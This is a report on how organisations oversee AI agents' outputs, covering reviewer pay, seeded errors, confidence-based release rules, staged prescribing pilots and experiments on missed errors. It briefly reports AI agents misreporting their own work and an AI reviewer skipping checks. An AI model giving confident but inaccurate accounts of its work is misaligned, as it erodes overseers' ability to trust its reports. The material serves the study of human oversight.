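An organisation can encourage reviewers to check by paying them more when the final output is correct. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, of the Wharton business school, argue that this becomes more expensive as AI gets better, because people need more pay to keep looking for errors as errors become rarer. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine, even where a person and an AI working together would give the best results, a rational manager may delay adopting the better AI, use it without oversight and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people alert.

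*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves a more general version. In its model, the employer can observe whether outputs are correct but not how hard the reviewer tried. More effort raises the catch rate, with diminishing returns, and becomes increasingly burdensome for the reviewer. Pay cannot be negative.

The first theorem covers reviewers who care only about their average pay and whose pay rises linearly with the number of correct outputs. To keep their effort above a given level, the employer has to pay at least C/p on average, where p is the agent's error rate and C is a constant that depends on that level. If the agent's errors become ten times rarer, this minimum becomes ten times higher.

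When a reviewer is paid for correct outputs, the payment needed to keep them checking equally well rises as the agent makes fewer errors. Suppose the agent gets a share p of its outputs wrong, and a reviewer who makes an effort e, between 0 and 1, catches a share e of those errors. The effort costs the reviewer e²/2 dollars per output, and the employer pays the reviewer B dollars for every output that ends up correct. The reviewer's expected payoff per output, net of effort, is B[1 − p(1 − e)] − e²/2, which is highest when e = pB. For a catch rate of 80%, the employer must set B at 0.8/p, which is $8 per correct output if the agent is wrong 10% of the time, $80 if it is wrong 1% of the time and $800 if it is wrong 0.1% of the time. In each case, the effort costs the reviewer only 32 cents per output.

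Reviewers earn almost all of this money because the agent is accurate. At an error rate of 1%, the employer pays a reviewer who approves everything unread an average of $79.20 per output. A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors gets $79.84, or 64 cents more.

A cleverer rule, such as a bonus for exceeding a high accuracy target, does not avoid the waste. The second theorem covers every rule under which pay depends on accuracy and never falls when one more output is correct, including targets, random spot checks and pay based on agreement with other reviewers. Under any such rule, the pay needed to sustain effort still grows without limit as the agent's error rate approaches zero. Spot checks do not help because a randomly chosen output from a good agent will nearly always be correct, whether or not anybody has read it.

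The minimum pay in the second theorem grows much more slowly than in the first. For reviewers who care only about average pay, it rises in proportion to the logarithm of 1/p. When the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, this minimum triples, while the minimum for straight-line pay rises a hundredfold. It is only a lower limit, so an actual scheme may need to pay much more. The theorem therefore rules out a permanent solution based on accuracy, but it does not show how expensive the best such scheme would be at the error rates organisations face today.

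If the agent's error rate is below the organisation's own threshold, the organisation is better off without the checks and loses nothing when reviewers stop. The paradox does harm when the error rate is above that threshold but still too low to give reviewers a reason to check.

### Bonuses on seeded errors

Yin and colleagues propose motivating reviewers by rewarding them for catching seeded errors, which are mistakes the employer puts into the work on purpose. The employer puts an error into a random share s of the outputs and pays a bonus b each time the reviewer corrects one. Reviewers cannot tell which outputs have seeded errors, so they have to check every output. Organisations can also use seeded errors to measure catch rates.

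With the same effort cost as before, the reviewer's best choice is e = sb, which does not depend on the agent's error rate. If 5% of outputs contain a seeded error and the bonus is $16, the reviewer catches 80% of errors, whether the agent is wrong 10% of the time or almost never.

For a batch of 1,000 invoices, the company would plant 50 errors, and the reviewer would correct 40 of them and earn $640 in bonuses. If the company paid for accuracy instead and the agent were wrong 1% of the time, the same catch rate would cost nearly $80,000. With planted errors, the company would still have to pay a basic wage, prepare the errors, and remove the ten that the reviewer missed before they reached the books.

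Seeded errors keep the total bill steady, but checking still becomes worse value as the agent improves. When the agent's error rate is 10%, the $640 pays for about 76 corrections of the agent's own errors, at about $8 each. At 0.1%, it pays for less than one on average, at about $840 per correction. Below some error rate, accepting the errors is still cheaper than checking for them.

The scheme also depends on reviewers not recognising the seeded errors. Yin and colleagues recommend using mistakes that the agent made in the past and people have since corrected, because they don't look artificial. If partial recognition leads the reviewer to put the chance of a seeded error in an ordinary invoice at 4% instead of 5%, effort on ordinary invoices falls from 80% to 64%. If the reviewer can recognise every seeded error before starting to read, effort on the other invoices falls to zero.

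Yin and colleagues argue that seeded errors may be easier to correct than natural ones, provided that finding them takes the same careful reading. That condition is demanding, because reviewers would have no incentive to compare bank details if the seeded errors on invoices were all wrong categories. Yin and colleagues also have not tested the scheme on people. Their experiments use real data sets, including an opinion survey and protein measurements, but simulated reviewers, who respond to bonuses as the theory predicts. In one variant, the simulated reviewers responded only 25% to 75% as strongly as expected, and the scheme still did better than the alternatives.

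An employer can also keep people attentive by changing the agent. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn’t Necessarily the Best AI* describes a model by the economist Susan Athey in which an employer may do best with an AI whose recommendations conflict with its users' preferences. People have a reason to stay attentive if they dislike what happens when they don't. For a reviewer who already bears the full consequences of mistakes, a worse agent would only add work.

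### Recruiters with a better and a worse algorithm

The best-known experiment on whether worse AI keeps people alert predates today's agents. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to decide which applicants to interview for a software engineering job, based only on mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua knew the applicants' ability from an international test of adult skills. Some recruiters had no help. Others saw recommendations from one of three algorithms, which were right 100%, about 85% or about 75% of the time, and Dell'Acqua told them how accurate theirs was. Each recruiter judged 44 applications, the first 12 for practice. They earned their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, and a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

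Recruiters with the 75% algorithm spent more time on each application than those with the 85% algorithm, opened more sections of it and followed the recommendations less often. They also scored higher on a ten-point scale that combined whether a decision was right with how confident the recruiter was. Almost all of the benefit of the worse algorithm came from experienced recruiters.

The result for decisions alone is much weaker. Collins (2024) calculates in *Human-AI collaboration* that recruiters were right 75.4% of the time with the worse algorithm, 74.4% with the better one and 72.3% with none. The gap between the two algorithms was not statistically significant. The difference in the ten-point score only just reached significance, and only after Dell'Acqua added further statistical controls. Collins expects the effects on time and effort to replicate better than the effect on accuracy.

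Collins also points out that the 85%-accurate algorithm would have done far better without the recruiters. To bring its accuracy down to 74%, they must have overturned at least one in eight of its correct recommendations, and more if they also corrected some of its mistakes. Extra attention would have helped only if the recruiters could tell good recommendations from bad ones. Lijo's model doesn't include this problem because it assumes that reviewers never spoil correct work.

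The experiment does not isolate the effect of the error rate either. Recruiters with the better algorithm read that it had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the others read that it had performed "well" and made "some". Collins suspects these words mattered more than the percentages. Dell'Acqua also gave everyone the same bonus terms, so the experiment cannot show whether higher pay would have kept recruiters working.

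Lijo later ran a test that varied only the stated error rate, but with AI models as reviewers instead of people. A Claude model reviewed short financial briefs with nine figures each, and it could look up the true figures in company filings. Lijo told it to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as ten hours. By that count, checking all nine figures saves time on average if more than 4.5% of briefs contain an error. When Lijo stated the true error rate, the model checked either none or all of the figures in 96% of reviews. It checked none in most reviews at an error rate of 2%, all nine in about half at 5%, and all nine in every review at 10% or higher.

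Lijo then took 40 briefs from a set in which 30% contained an error and told the reviewer that the rate was 3%. The reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. When Lijo gave the true rate for the same briefs, none went out with a wrong figure. The reviewer corrected every error that a lookup exposed, so the wrong figures that went out were all ones it had not looked up. Adding a warning to treat the stated record as unverified made little difference. The test shows that a reviewer that calculates whether a check is worth its price will stop checking when it believes the agent rarely makes errors. It provides no evidence about human recruiters, who have no price list and get tired or bored.

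### Duty and liability

Many professionals would object that they do not check work for bonuses. An accountant reads the figures because that is the job, or because a serious mistake could end a career. A better agent affects these motives differently.

Fear of the consequences, like any other stake in the result, keeps people checking at lower error rates, but the benefit of checking still shrinks as the AI makes fewer errors. Huang and colleagues include a private loss from failure in their model and still multiply the benefit of checking by the AI's error rate. In Lijo's example, a reviewer who expected to suffer the equivalent of 6,000 minutes for a missed error would check until the agent's error rate fell below 0.08%. That is a tenth of the company's own threshold, so a frightened reviewer may also check much more than the employer would want.

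Holding reviewers liable for missed errors avoids the enormous pay in the theorems, which assume that pay cannot be negative. In the example with dollar amounts, when the agent is wrong 1% of the time, a penalty of $80 for each missed error would produce the same 80% catch rate as a bonus of $80 for each correct output. Reviewers would pay an average of only 16 cents per output in penalties. But the penalty has to grow as errors become rarer, to $800 at an error rate of 0.1% and $8,000 at 0.01%. If the organisation traces only one missed error in ten back to the reviewer, each penalty has to be ten times as large. Few employers could impose such penalties on ordinary staff, although losing a professional licence may cost as much.

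A sense of duty need not weaken as agents improve. Someone who thinks it dishonest to sign a document without reading it has the same reason to read it whether the agent is wrong 10% of the time or 0.1%. The payment models leave this motive out, so their conclusions do not follow where it is strong. Knowledge at Wharton reports that professional norms alone are not enough to sustain attention when AI rarely fails, but neither the contracting argument nor the theorems of Yin and colleagues test this against the behaviour of real professionals.

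Some indirect evidence suggests that duty does not reliably make people check when they have less reason to. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study were experienced professionals, and many said their main goal was to meet the client's requirements, yet they put in less effort when the algorithm was better. In Wu and colleagues' survey of coding agent users, for most types of action, people who worked on safety-critical systems reported more approvals without close review than others did. Neither study measured how strongly people felt obliged to check.

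AI may also change who does the reviewing, because people differ in how conscientious they are. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (2026) models academics who, when a journal asks them to review a paper, can decline, do the work themselves or let an AI do it. While AI is weak, the less conscientious decline. Once it is good enough, they accept and submit its work, so the journal gets more reviewers but less effort from each on average. If the same happened inside a company, staff who would once have avoided checking duties might volunteer for them and leave the work to AI.

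Concern for reputation can make results worse, because a reviewer who wants to look independent may override an agent that is right. In an experiment with an AI that was right 85% of the time, *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) found that workers gained less from its recommendations when others could see how much they relied on it. Without its help, no worker had been more accurate than the AI. With its help, some were right more than 85% of the time, but about a quarter fewer workers achieved this when their reliance was visible.

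Even a reliable sense of duty does not reduce the time that checking takes. Suppose a conscientious reviewer in Lijo's example still spends 12 minutes on every draft after the agent's error rate has fallen to 0.5%. Each check saves an average of 2.7 minutes, so the company loses more than nine minutes per draft.

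## How an organisation decides which outputs a person must see

An organisation that cannot check every output can have its reviewers read a random sample or the outputs that seem most likely to be wrong. Reading the suspicious outputs catches more errors only if the organisation looks for the right warning signs. Suppose the invoice company's reviewers catch 80% of the errors in the invoices they read. If they read the most suspicious half of the invoices and that half contained only 30 of the 100 errors, 76 errors would get through, compared with 60 if they chose half at random.

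Reviewing a random sample also helps estimate how often the agent is wrong. If reviewers read 200 random invoices and correct 16, the agent's error rate is about 8% if they catch every error, or about 10% if they catch 80% of them. Reviewing only suspicious invoices would not give an overall error rate, because nobody would have checked the ordinary ones. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed use both methods.

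Reviewing every output still makes sense when one missed error could do irreversible damage, when most outputs need correcting, or when the organisation cannot tell beforehand which outputs are likely to be wrong.

### When confidence is a useful guide

A common way to find likely errors is to have the agent state how confident it is in each output. The organisation sets a threshold, uses the outputs above it without review and sends the rest to a person. This works if the stated confidence is lower when the agent is wrong, even if the figures are inaccurate. Suppose an agent reports 99% confidence in every invoice it codes correctly and 97% in every invoice it gets wrong. The 97% is far too high, but a threshold of 98% would send all the errors to a reviewer and nothing else. Another agent might report 90% for every invoice and be right 90% of the time, which is accurate but doesn't help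 the organisation choose which invoices to review.

The standard measure of this, AUROC, is the chance that a random correct output has a higher confidence score than a random wrong one. It is 0.5 if confidence is no guide and 1 if it separates the two perfectly. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the company Scale AI, reports values between 0.56 and 0.71 for 16 AI systems that audited hospital records. Confidence was therefore a weak guide, and it was no better in the more accurate systems.

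An organisation can also look for warning signs in its own records. Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, studied a multinational company's log of 251,734 purchasing cases, from order to invoice payment. Under their rule, a person takes over if the company has met a situation fewer than 50 times, if a lot of money is at stake, or if past cases continued from that situation in too many different ways. They set the limit on this variety at 2 bits, the uncertainty of a choice between four equally likely options.

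With these settings, 72.2% of steps needed no human review, but only 49.6% of cases ran from start to finish without it, because a typical case has several steps. With a stricter limit of 1.5 bits, the shares fell to 53.3% and 7.1%. Pal and Bhattacharya then simulated a simple agent that always took the most common next step. In later cases, 63.7% of the steps it took without review matched what had happened next, so some steps were wrong even in familiar situations.

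### Choosing the cheapest rule that meets a target

Chatrath and colleagues propose READY, a method for testing a review rule before relying on it. The organisation first defines success for the task. It then runs the agent on cases with known answers and splits the cases into two halves. On the first half, it looks for the cheapest review rule that makes enough of the final results correct. It then tests that rule, unchanged, on the second half. The rule qualifies only if the results from the second half support, with 95% confidence, a success rate at or above the target.

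Suppose the agent's output goes out unreviewed in a share c of cases and is right in a share a of those. If the final result is right in a share h of the cases that people review, then:

overall success rate = ca + (1 − c)h

The escaped error rate is whatever remains. The test on new cases matters because a rule that looks best among many candidates often does so by chance. When Chatrath and colleagues chose rules that only just met the target on the first half, 46% met it on the second. When they required rules to beat the target by five percentage points on the first half, 95% met it on the second.

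They tried the method on 750 clinical audits. Each consisted of a patient's record and a question, such as whether a patient in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent searched the record, applied the medical standard and answered yes, no or one of two kinds of "indeterminate". It also stated its confidence. The target was for 76% of final verdicts to be right. Two of the 16 systems, from OpenAI and Anthropic, were almost equally accurate without review:

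| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Right without review (first half of cases) | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| AUROC of stated confidence (first half) | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| New cases sent to a person, if reviewers are right 90% of the time | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Final verdicts right on new cases, on the same assumption | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| New cases sent to a person, if reviewers are right 80% of the time | 68.8% | 41.6% |

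GPT-5.4 needed a third more review than Sonnet 5 because its confidence predicted its errors less well. If reviewers were also right in 90% of randomly chosen cases, random sampling would have required reviewing almost half of the cases for either system. Choosing cases by confidence instead reduced the share needing review by 19 percentage points for Sonnet 5, and by less than half as much for GPT-5.4.

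Comparisons at a single target are rough, however, because some systems use only a few confidence values, so the organisation can change the amount of review only in jumps. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate on the first half, and Qwen's confidence was the better guide. But Qwen needed review for 61.9% of outputs and MiniMax for only 33.9%, because the nearest threshold available for Qwen was much stricter than necessary.

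The results on new cases also imply that Sonnet 5 was confident enough to keep about 46% of its wrong verdicts, so even a careful reviewer would never see them.

The amount of review also depends on what counts as success. When Chatrath and colleagues counted a correct verdict as a success only if the agent had made no serious procedural mistake, the share of Sonnet 5's verdicts needing review rose from 29.6% to 41.6%. For two of Google's Gemini models, it rose from about 38% to 100%.

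Choosing cases by confidence alone was not clearly better than a cruder rule, which sent a person every "indeterminate" verdict and any yes or no verdict with low confidence. Averaged across all the targets tested, the cruder rule sent 48.9% of cases to a person, compared with 53.0% for confidence alone. Chatrath and colleagues had expected the cruder rule to waste reviewers' time, but "indeterminate" verdicts were right only 49% of the time, compared with 76% for the others, so the type of verdict was a useful warning sign.

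### What READY assumes about reviewers

No person reviewed these audits. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would reach the right verdict in 90% of the cases they saw, which includes cases the agent had already got right. The published figures imply that Sonnet 5 was right in about 55% of them, so reviewers would have to catch about 78% of its wrong verdicts to reach 90%, even if they spoiled none of the right ones. Factory inspectors usually catch a similar share of defects, but these are the cases that the agent found hard, and people may find them hard too.

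When Chatrath and colleagues lowered the assumed accuracy of reviewers to 80%, the share of cases they had to review rose to 68.8% for GPT-5.4 and 41.6% for Sonnet 5. For nine of the 16 systems, every case went to a person. With the five-point margin, a rule had to get 81% of verdicts right on the first half, which it could do only if the agent was right more often than the reviewers on the cases it kept.

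Reviewer quality also limits what any rule can achieve. When reviewers were right 90% of the time, meeting an 85% accuracy target required them to see more than 90% of every system's cases. The 76% target would allow nearly one audit in four to be wrong.

An organisation can measure its reviewers' accuracy instead of assuming it. For each frozen rule, Chatrath and colleagues calculate the minimum reviewer accuracy at which the rule qualifies. This is 80.5% for GPT-5.4's rule and 67.7% for Sonnet 5's, so an organisation whose reviewers are right 75% of the time could use only Sonnet 5's rule.

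### Testing release rules against expert judgements

READY counts errors in reviewed and unreviewed work together. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, look only at the answers an organisation uses without review, and their method limits the share of these that are wrong to a tolerance α.

In one workflow that researchers have studied, one model writes an answer, and a second model, the verifier, scores it from 0 to 1 and comments on it. If the score reaches a threshold, the workflow releases the answer. Otherwise the first model revises it and the verifier scores it again. If no answer passes within a set number of rounds, the task goes to a human expert. A release rule consists of a threshold and a limit on rounds.

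Before deployment, the organisation runs the workflow on pilot tasks, with a randomly chosen threshold for each. An expert judges the first answer that passes. When the organisation has collected a fixed number of judgements, it counts, for each rule, the R judged answers that the rule would have released and the B errors among them. It then calculates how likely it would be to see so few errors if the rule's true error rate were α:

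p-value = P(Bin(R, α) ≤ B)

Bin(R, α) is the number of errors among R answers when each has probability α of being wrong. A small p-value is evidence that the rule's error rate is below the tolerance.

Testing many rules creates another risk, that an unsafe rule will pass by luck. Cho and Sun compare 30 rules, which combine three thresholds with ten round limits. If all 30 had an error rate of exactly α and each had a 10% chance of passing, three would pass on average. They therefore make each test stricter, so that the chance of approving even one unsafe rule is at most δ. The organisation then uses whichever approved rule released the largest share of pilot tasks. If no rule passes, experts do all the work.

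With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen rule's error rate among released answers is no higher than α. This guarantee holds even if the verifier's scores predict quality poorly, because the evidence comes from the experts. With α at 5% and δ at 10%, a rule that allows all ten rounds is certain to pass if experts find no errors in 88 released answers, or one error in 128.

Cho and Sun tested the method on 8,495 questions about company financial reports. The workflow's answers were right 54% of the time in the first round and 89% in the tenth, so releasing all of them would have exceeded the 5% tolerance. The workflow released an average of 2.50% of answers to new questions with 1,000 expert judgements, and 24.17% with 5,000. In both cases, about 1.20% of the released answers were wrong.

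These averages come from 30 repetitions, and in each one the outcome was close to all or nothing. No rule passed in 27 of the repetitions with 1,000 judgements, but one particular rule passed in 29 of them with 5,000. That rule required a perfect score from the verifier within ten rounds, and it released 25% of answers. The AI was equally good in both cases, and the extra judgements only provided more evidence for trusting it.

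Gathering that evidence takes a lot of work. If judging an answer takes as long as answering a question, and the pilot work has no other use, an organisation that collects 5,000 judgements has to process about 20,700 further questions before it saves any time. Relying on the verifier alone would be less work, but in Cho and Sun's tests this either exceeded the error tolerance or released almost no answers. When they released answers after five scores in a row of at least 0.95, the workflow handled 76.9% of questions and 5.72% of its answers were wrong. When they required three perfect scores in a row, none of the released answers were wrong, but the workflow handled only 1.3% of questions.

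A safe rule can also fail the test. On a set of harder questions, the rule that required a perfect score had an error rate of 1.48%, but 800 judgements were never enough to approve it at a tolerance of 5%. At a tolerance of 10%, it passed in 22 of 30 repetitions. The number of judgements needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between the error rate and the tolerance. In one set of simulations, 600 judgements were enough for a gap of five percentage points, but a gap of one point required 16,300.

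### Why a stricter threshold may not reduce errors

Raising the threshold seems an obvious way to make released answers more reliable. But in this workflow, it also changes which answers go out. If an answer no longer passes, the model writes another, and the one that eventually passes may be worse. Cho and Sun prove that this can happen with an example of three tasks. In each task, the first and third answers are right and the second is wrong. The verifier gives these scores:

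| Task | First answer (right) | Second answer (wrong) | Third answer (right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With a threshold of 0.25, the workflow releases the first answer to A, the second to B and the third to C, and one of the three is wrong. With a threshold of 0.5, A's correct first answer no longer passes, so the workflow releases the wrong second answer and two of the three are wrong. With a threshold of 0.75, it releases the third answer every time, and all three are right.

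The example is artificial, and stricter thresholds did help with the harder finance questions. Among answers that passed in the first round, 13.5% were wrong at a threshold of 0.90 and 12.2% at 0.95. Allowing a second round at 0.90 raised the error rate to 14.4%, but at a threshold of 1.00, allowing ten rounds instead of one lowered it from 6.3% to 1.5%. The 6.3% represents only two errors in 32 answers. An organisation cannot tell whether a change will raise or lower the error rate without checking the answers that the new rule releases.

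### Relaxing review in stages

An organisation without a stock of past cases can start by reviewing everything and review less as evidence accumulates. A prescribing pilot that began in Utah in October 2026 does this in unusually explicit stages, although it serves patients, not an organisation's own staff. An AI system from Nolla Health issues initial prescriptions for acne from a short list of topical treatments. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, for Becker's Hospital Review, that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. Physicians review decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, then check a weekly sample.

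The biggest change comes with patient 101, when physicians stop checking prescriptions before patients use them. From then on, every error the AI makes reaches a patient, who may already be using the treatment when a physician reads the file. Later review can still shorten the harm and measure the error rate, and the short list of treatments limits the harm even without review.

The early stages provide only modest evidence. If physicians found no errors in the first 100 prescriptions, they could be 95% confident that the error rate was below about 3%. After 500 prescriptions without an error, that limit would fall to about 0.6%. A mistake that the AI makes in one of every 200 prescriptions, on average, has a 61% chance of not appearing in the first 100.

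When an organisation ends prior review after a set number of cases, it also matters how it counts them. In an earlier Utah pilot, an AI system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Healthesystems describes review before renewal for the first 250 patients, review afterwards for the next 1,000, and then a monthly review. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, instead describes prior review of the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, followed by random checks of about 10%. The pilot covers 192 drugs, so 250 patients would average little more than one per drug. A good record on common drugs could then end prior review for drugs that the AI had hardly handled, which is less likely if renewals are counted by class.

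### When the experts are wrong

All these methods treat an expert's judgement as the truth. Suppose the experts who judge pilot answers miss 20% of the errors. A release rule with a true error rate of 6% would then appear to have a rate of 4.8%, and with enough judgements it would probably pass at a tolerance of 5%. The effective tolerance would be 6.25%. If experts instead marked correct answers as wrong, a safe rule would look dangerous, and experts would keep doing work they could have left to the agent.

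Cho and Sun took their "expert" judgements from the data set's own answers and a grading program, which they corrected with help from an AI coding tool, so they did not test how well experts judge. They also left out 377 questions whose answers they could not reliably determine. An organisation cannot leave such questions out of its daily work, and they are probably the ones its experts disagree on.

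The reviewers' independence is also a concern in Utah. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes early results in which the AI mostly agreed with physicians, but the physicians were Doctronic's own and the sample was small. The state has since started an independent review.

### When the model or the work changes

A test result applies to the agent and the kind of work the organisation tested. Under READY, an organisation can recalculate the rule from saved results if it changes only its target or its estimate of reviewer quality. If it changes the agent, the agent's tools or the mix of cases, it must rerun the tests. Cho and Sun's guarantee likewise holds only if both models stay the same and new tasks resemble the pilot tasks.

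Frequent model updates can therefore cancel the time savings. A company with 1,000 finance questions a week would need about 21 weeks to recover the time spent on 5,000 judgements. If it replaced the model every three months and repeated the pilot each time, it would never recover that time. It could keep the old rule without repeating the pilot, but it would no longer know the error rate of its released answers, even if the new model were more accurate overall.

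Changes in the work are harder to notice. If a supplier redesigns its invoices and the agent misreads all of them with high confidence, reviewers who see only the invoices it read with low confidence will never see these errors. If they also check a random 5% of the high-confidence ones, and the supplier sends 100 invoices a week, they will almost certainly see at least one error in the first week. If the supplier sends ten, the chance is 40%.

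## Which errors reviewers catch and which they miss

Sending the outputs that need review to a person reduces errors only if that person notices what is wrong and acts on it. A reviewer may miss an error because the wrong output looks like a correct one, or may notice something odd and approve the output anyway. Psychologists distinguish these two failures using signal detection theory, which measures how well people can tell wrong from right separately from how readily they object.

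### Ability to detect errors and readiness to object

Suppose every invoice arouses some suspicion in the invoice company's reviewers. Wrong invoices arouse more on average, but the amount varies along a bell curve, so some wrong invoices look less suspicious than some correct ones. Each reviewer questions every invoice that arouses more than a certain amount. With 1,000 invoices, of which 100 are wrong, three reviewers might get these results:

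| Reviewer | Correct invoices questioned, out of 900 | Wrong invoices caught, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 |
| B | 18 | 53 |
| C | 18 | 80 |

A and B are equally good at telling wrong invoices from correct ones, but B needs a stronger suspicion before objecting. C is as reluctant to raise false alarms as B and still catches as many errors as A, which takes more ability. The theory measures that ability as:

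sensitivity = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer questions, and z(x) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share x of the area to its left. A's sensitivity is 0.84 − (−1.28), or 2.12. B's is 2.13, which differs from A's only because the table rounds to whole invoices, and C's is 2.90. A manager who looked only at catch rates would think B was the least able of the three, and might pay for training when B mainly needs encouragement to speak up.

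Reviewers who object to almost everything can also have high catch rates, which make them look better at spotting errors than they are. The factory inspectors in See's study rejected 85% of the defective parts but also 35% of the good ones, a sensitivity of 1.42. At A's false alarm rate of 10%, inspectors with that sensitivity would catch only about 56% of defects.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when other evidence shows it is wrong. It can make reviewers less ready to object, so that they see the conflict but side with the machine. It can also make them less able to spot errors, because they trust the machine and don't look at the other evidence at all. A missed error does not prove automation bias, because the same person might have made the same mistake without a machine. People can also err in the opposite direction, as the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's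 experiment did when they overruled correct recommendations.

### When objecting takes more work

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran an experiment that measured both missed errors and false alarms. They recruited 2,784 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and decided whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves, imitating errors that language models had made on the same kind of task. They measured performance on the last seven tables, where four figures were wrong and three were right.

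Half of the participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect. The other half also had to enter the right one, and they objected less often, so they accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics. The extra work therefore made people less ready to object but didn't change how well they could tell right figures from wrong ones. Whether that matters depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A company would rather question several correct payments than let one go to the wrong supplier.

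The type of error made a much larger difference. Participants caught 82% of errors in which the AI's figure had wrong digits, and about 77% of those in which it came from the wrong year or category. Anyone can see both kinds by comparing the figure with the table next to it. Participants caught only 31% of errors in which the figure was in the right place but broke a rule for valid answers, even though the rules were on the screen.

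Participants did even worse on one correct figure, which only 21% accepted. To see that it was right, they had to know that companies can count emissions from purchased electricity in two ways. People who do not understand the work will miss errors and raise false alarms, and making them more or less ready to object only trades one kind of mistake for the other.

Beck and colleagues also tested whether early experience with the AI affected later judgements. Participants whose first three figures were all correct did about as well on the remaining seven as those whose first three were all wrong. A few good results did not make people careless, at least over ten tables. Offering the most accurate tenth of participants a £0.75 bonus on top of the £1.95 payment made no clear difference either.

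Attitudes to AI predicted participants' performance better than age or sex did. Fewer than half of the participants had answered a survey on AI and automation a week before the task. Among them, those with more favourable views accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate, while sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. Because only some participants took the survey and attitudes can't be assigned at random, the result does not show that making reviewers more sceptical would improve their work.

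### Defects that leave no trace of failure

A silent defect is an error in output that looks finished and correct. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) compared silent defects with visible ones in an experiment with 36 people who could program in Python. Each participant used a coding agent for six short tasks. The agent's first attempt was correct in two, contained a silent defect in two and failed visibly in two.

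Participants could hand over the code only after it had passed a set of automatic checks, and the instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions. Code with a silent defect passed the checks, while code with a visible defect failed and a comment explained the problem. Participants readily identified the visible defects, but they found and fixed the silent defect in only 28 of the 71 tasks with usable results (39%). In 79% of the tasks where they did not, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

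Few of these failures came from people who did nothing. The researchers traced how far each participant got:

| What the participant did in the task | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Made further checks, but only general ones | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk that was not the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
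| Recognised and fixed the defect after a relevant test | 26 |
| Found and fixed the defect by reading and editing the code | 2 |

One task shows why general checks achieve so little. The agent had to write code that added up a customer's charges and subtracted refunds, but the code ignored refunds. It still gave the right answer for the example in the instructions and for a test with a cancelled charge. Participants could expose the defect only by entering a charge and an equal refund and noticing that the balance was not zero. This was one of the easier defects, and 75% of participants fixed it. Only 8% fixed the hardest one, so the average of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

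Participants were nearly as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed it, so their confidence was almost useless as a warning. Their sense of how thoroughly they had checked was more informative. When they felt they had been more thorough than usual, they had generally spent longer, run more tests of their own and caught more defects. The amount of typing was a misleading guide. When participants fixed the defect, they spent 62% of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking, compared with 43% when they missed it.

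After seeing how they had done on the first three tasks, participants fixed 51% of silent defects in the second round, compared with 28% in the first. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but more of their checks were relevant, and they understood the results better. Their confidence hardly changed. The improvement might be due to the feedback or simply to practice.

A visible failure may also have briefly made people look harder. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after such a failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct output came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and overall the researchers found no difference between silent defects that came before a visible failure and those that came after.

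### Shortcuts that developers take

Professional developers describe similar habits. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* reports interviews that Microsoft researchers conducted in July and August 2025 with 17 experienced users of coding agents, 12 of them from Microsoft. The developers rarely watched an agent work. They mostly checked its finished work, and used four shortcuts to make this manageable.

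Some developers judged the agent's work by its plan. They had often spent a lot of time on the plan, and rereading it was much quicker than reading the code. This works only if the agent followed the plan, and an agent's account of its own work is not reliable evidence that it did. One developer estimated that agents were wrong about their reasons 10% of the time while sounding very confident.

Others treated passed tests as proof that the code was correct. But tests check only the cases somebody thought to include, which is how the silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment got through. One developer argued that people could stop reading code if they made sure the tests covered everything the customer wanted. Reviewers would then have to check the tests instead, and they could overlook a missing case as easily as a missing line of code.

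Reviewers also commonly skimmed the agent's summary, its explanations or the names of its functions. Skimming can reveal a missing file or an unnecessary function, but it is much less likely to reveal that the program fails to subtract a refund, because nothing in the summary or the names would look wrong.

Developers trusted the agent most in the areas they knew least about. One said they usually had to trust the model when it used an unfamiliar software library. Another had released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding it looked legitimate. A third gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident if they agreed, but agreement is weak evidence if both agents tend to make the same mistakes.

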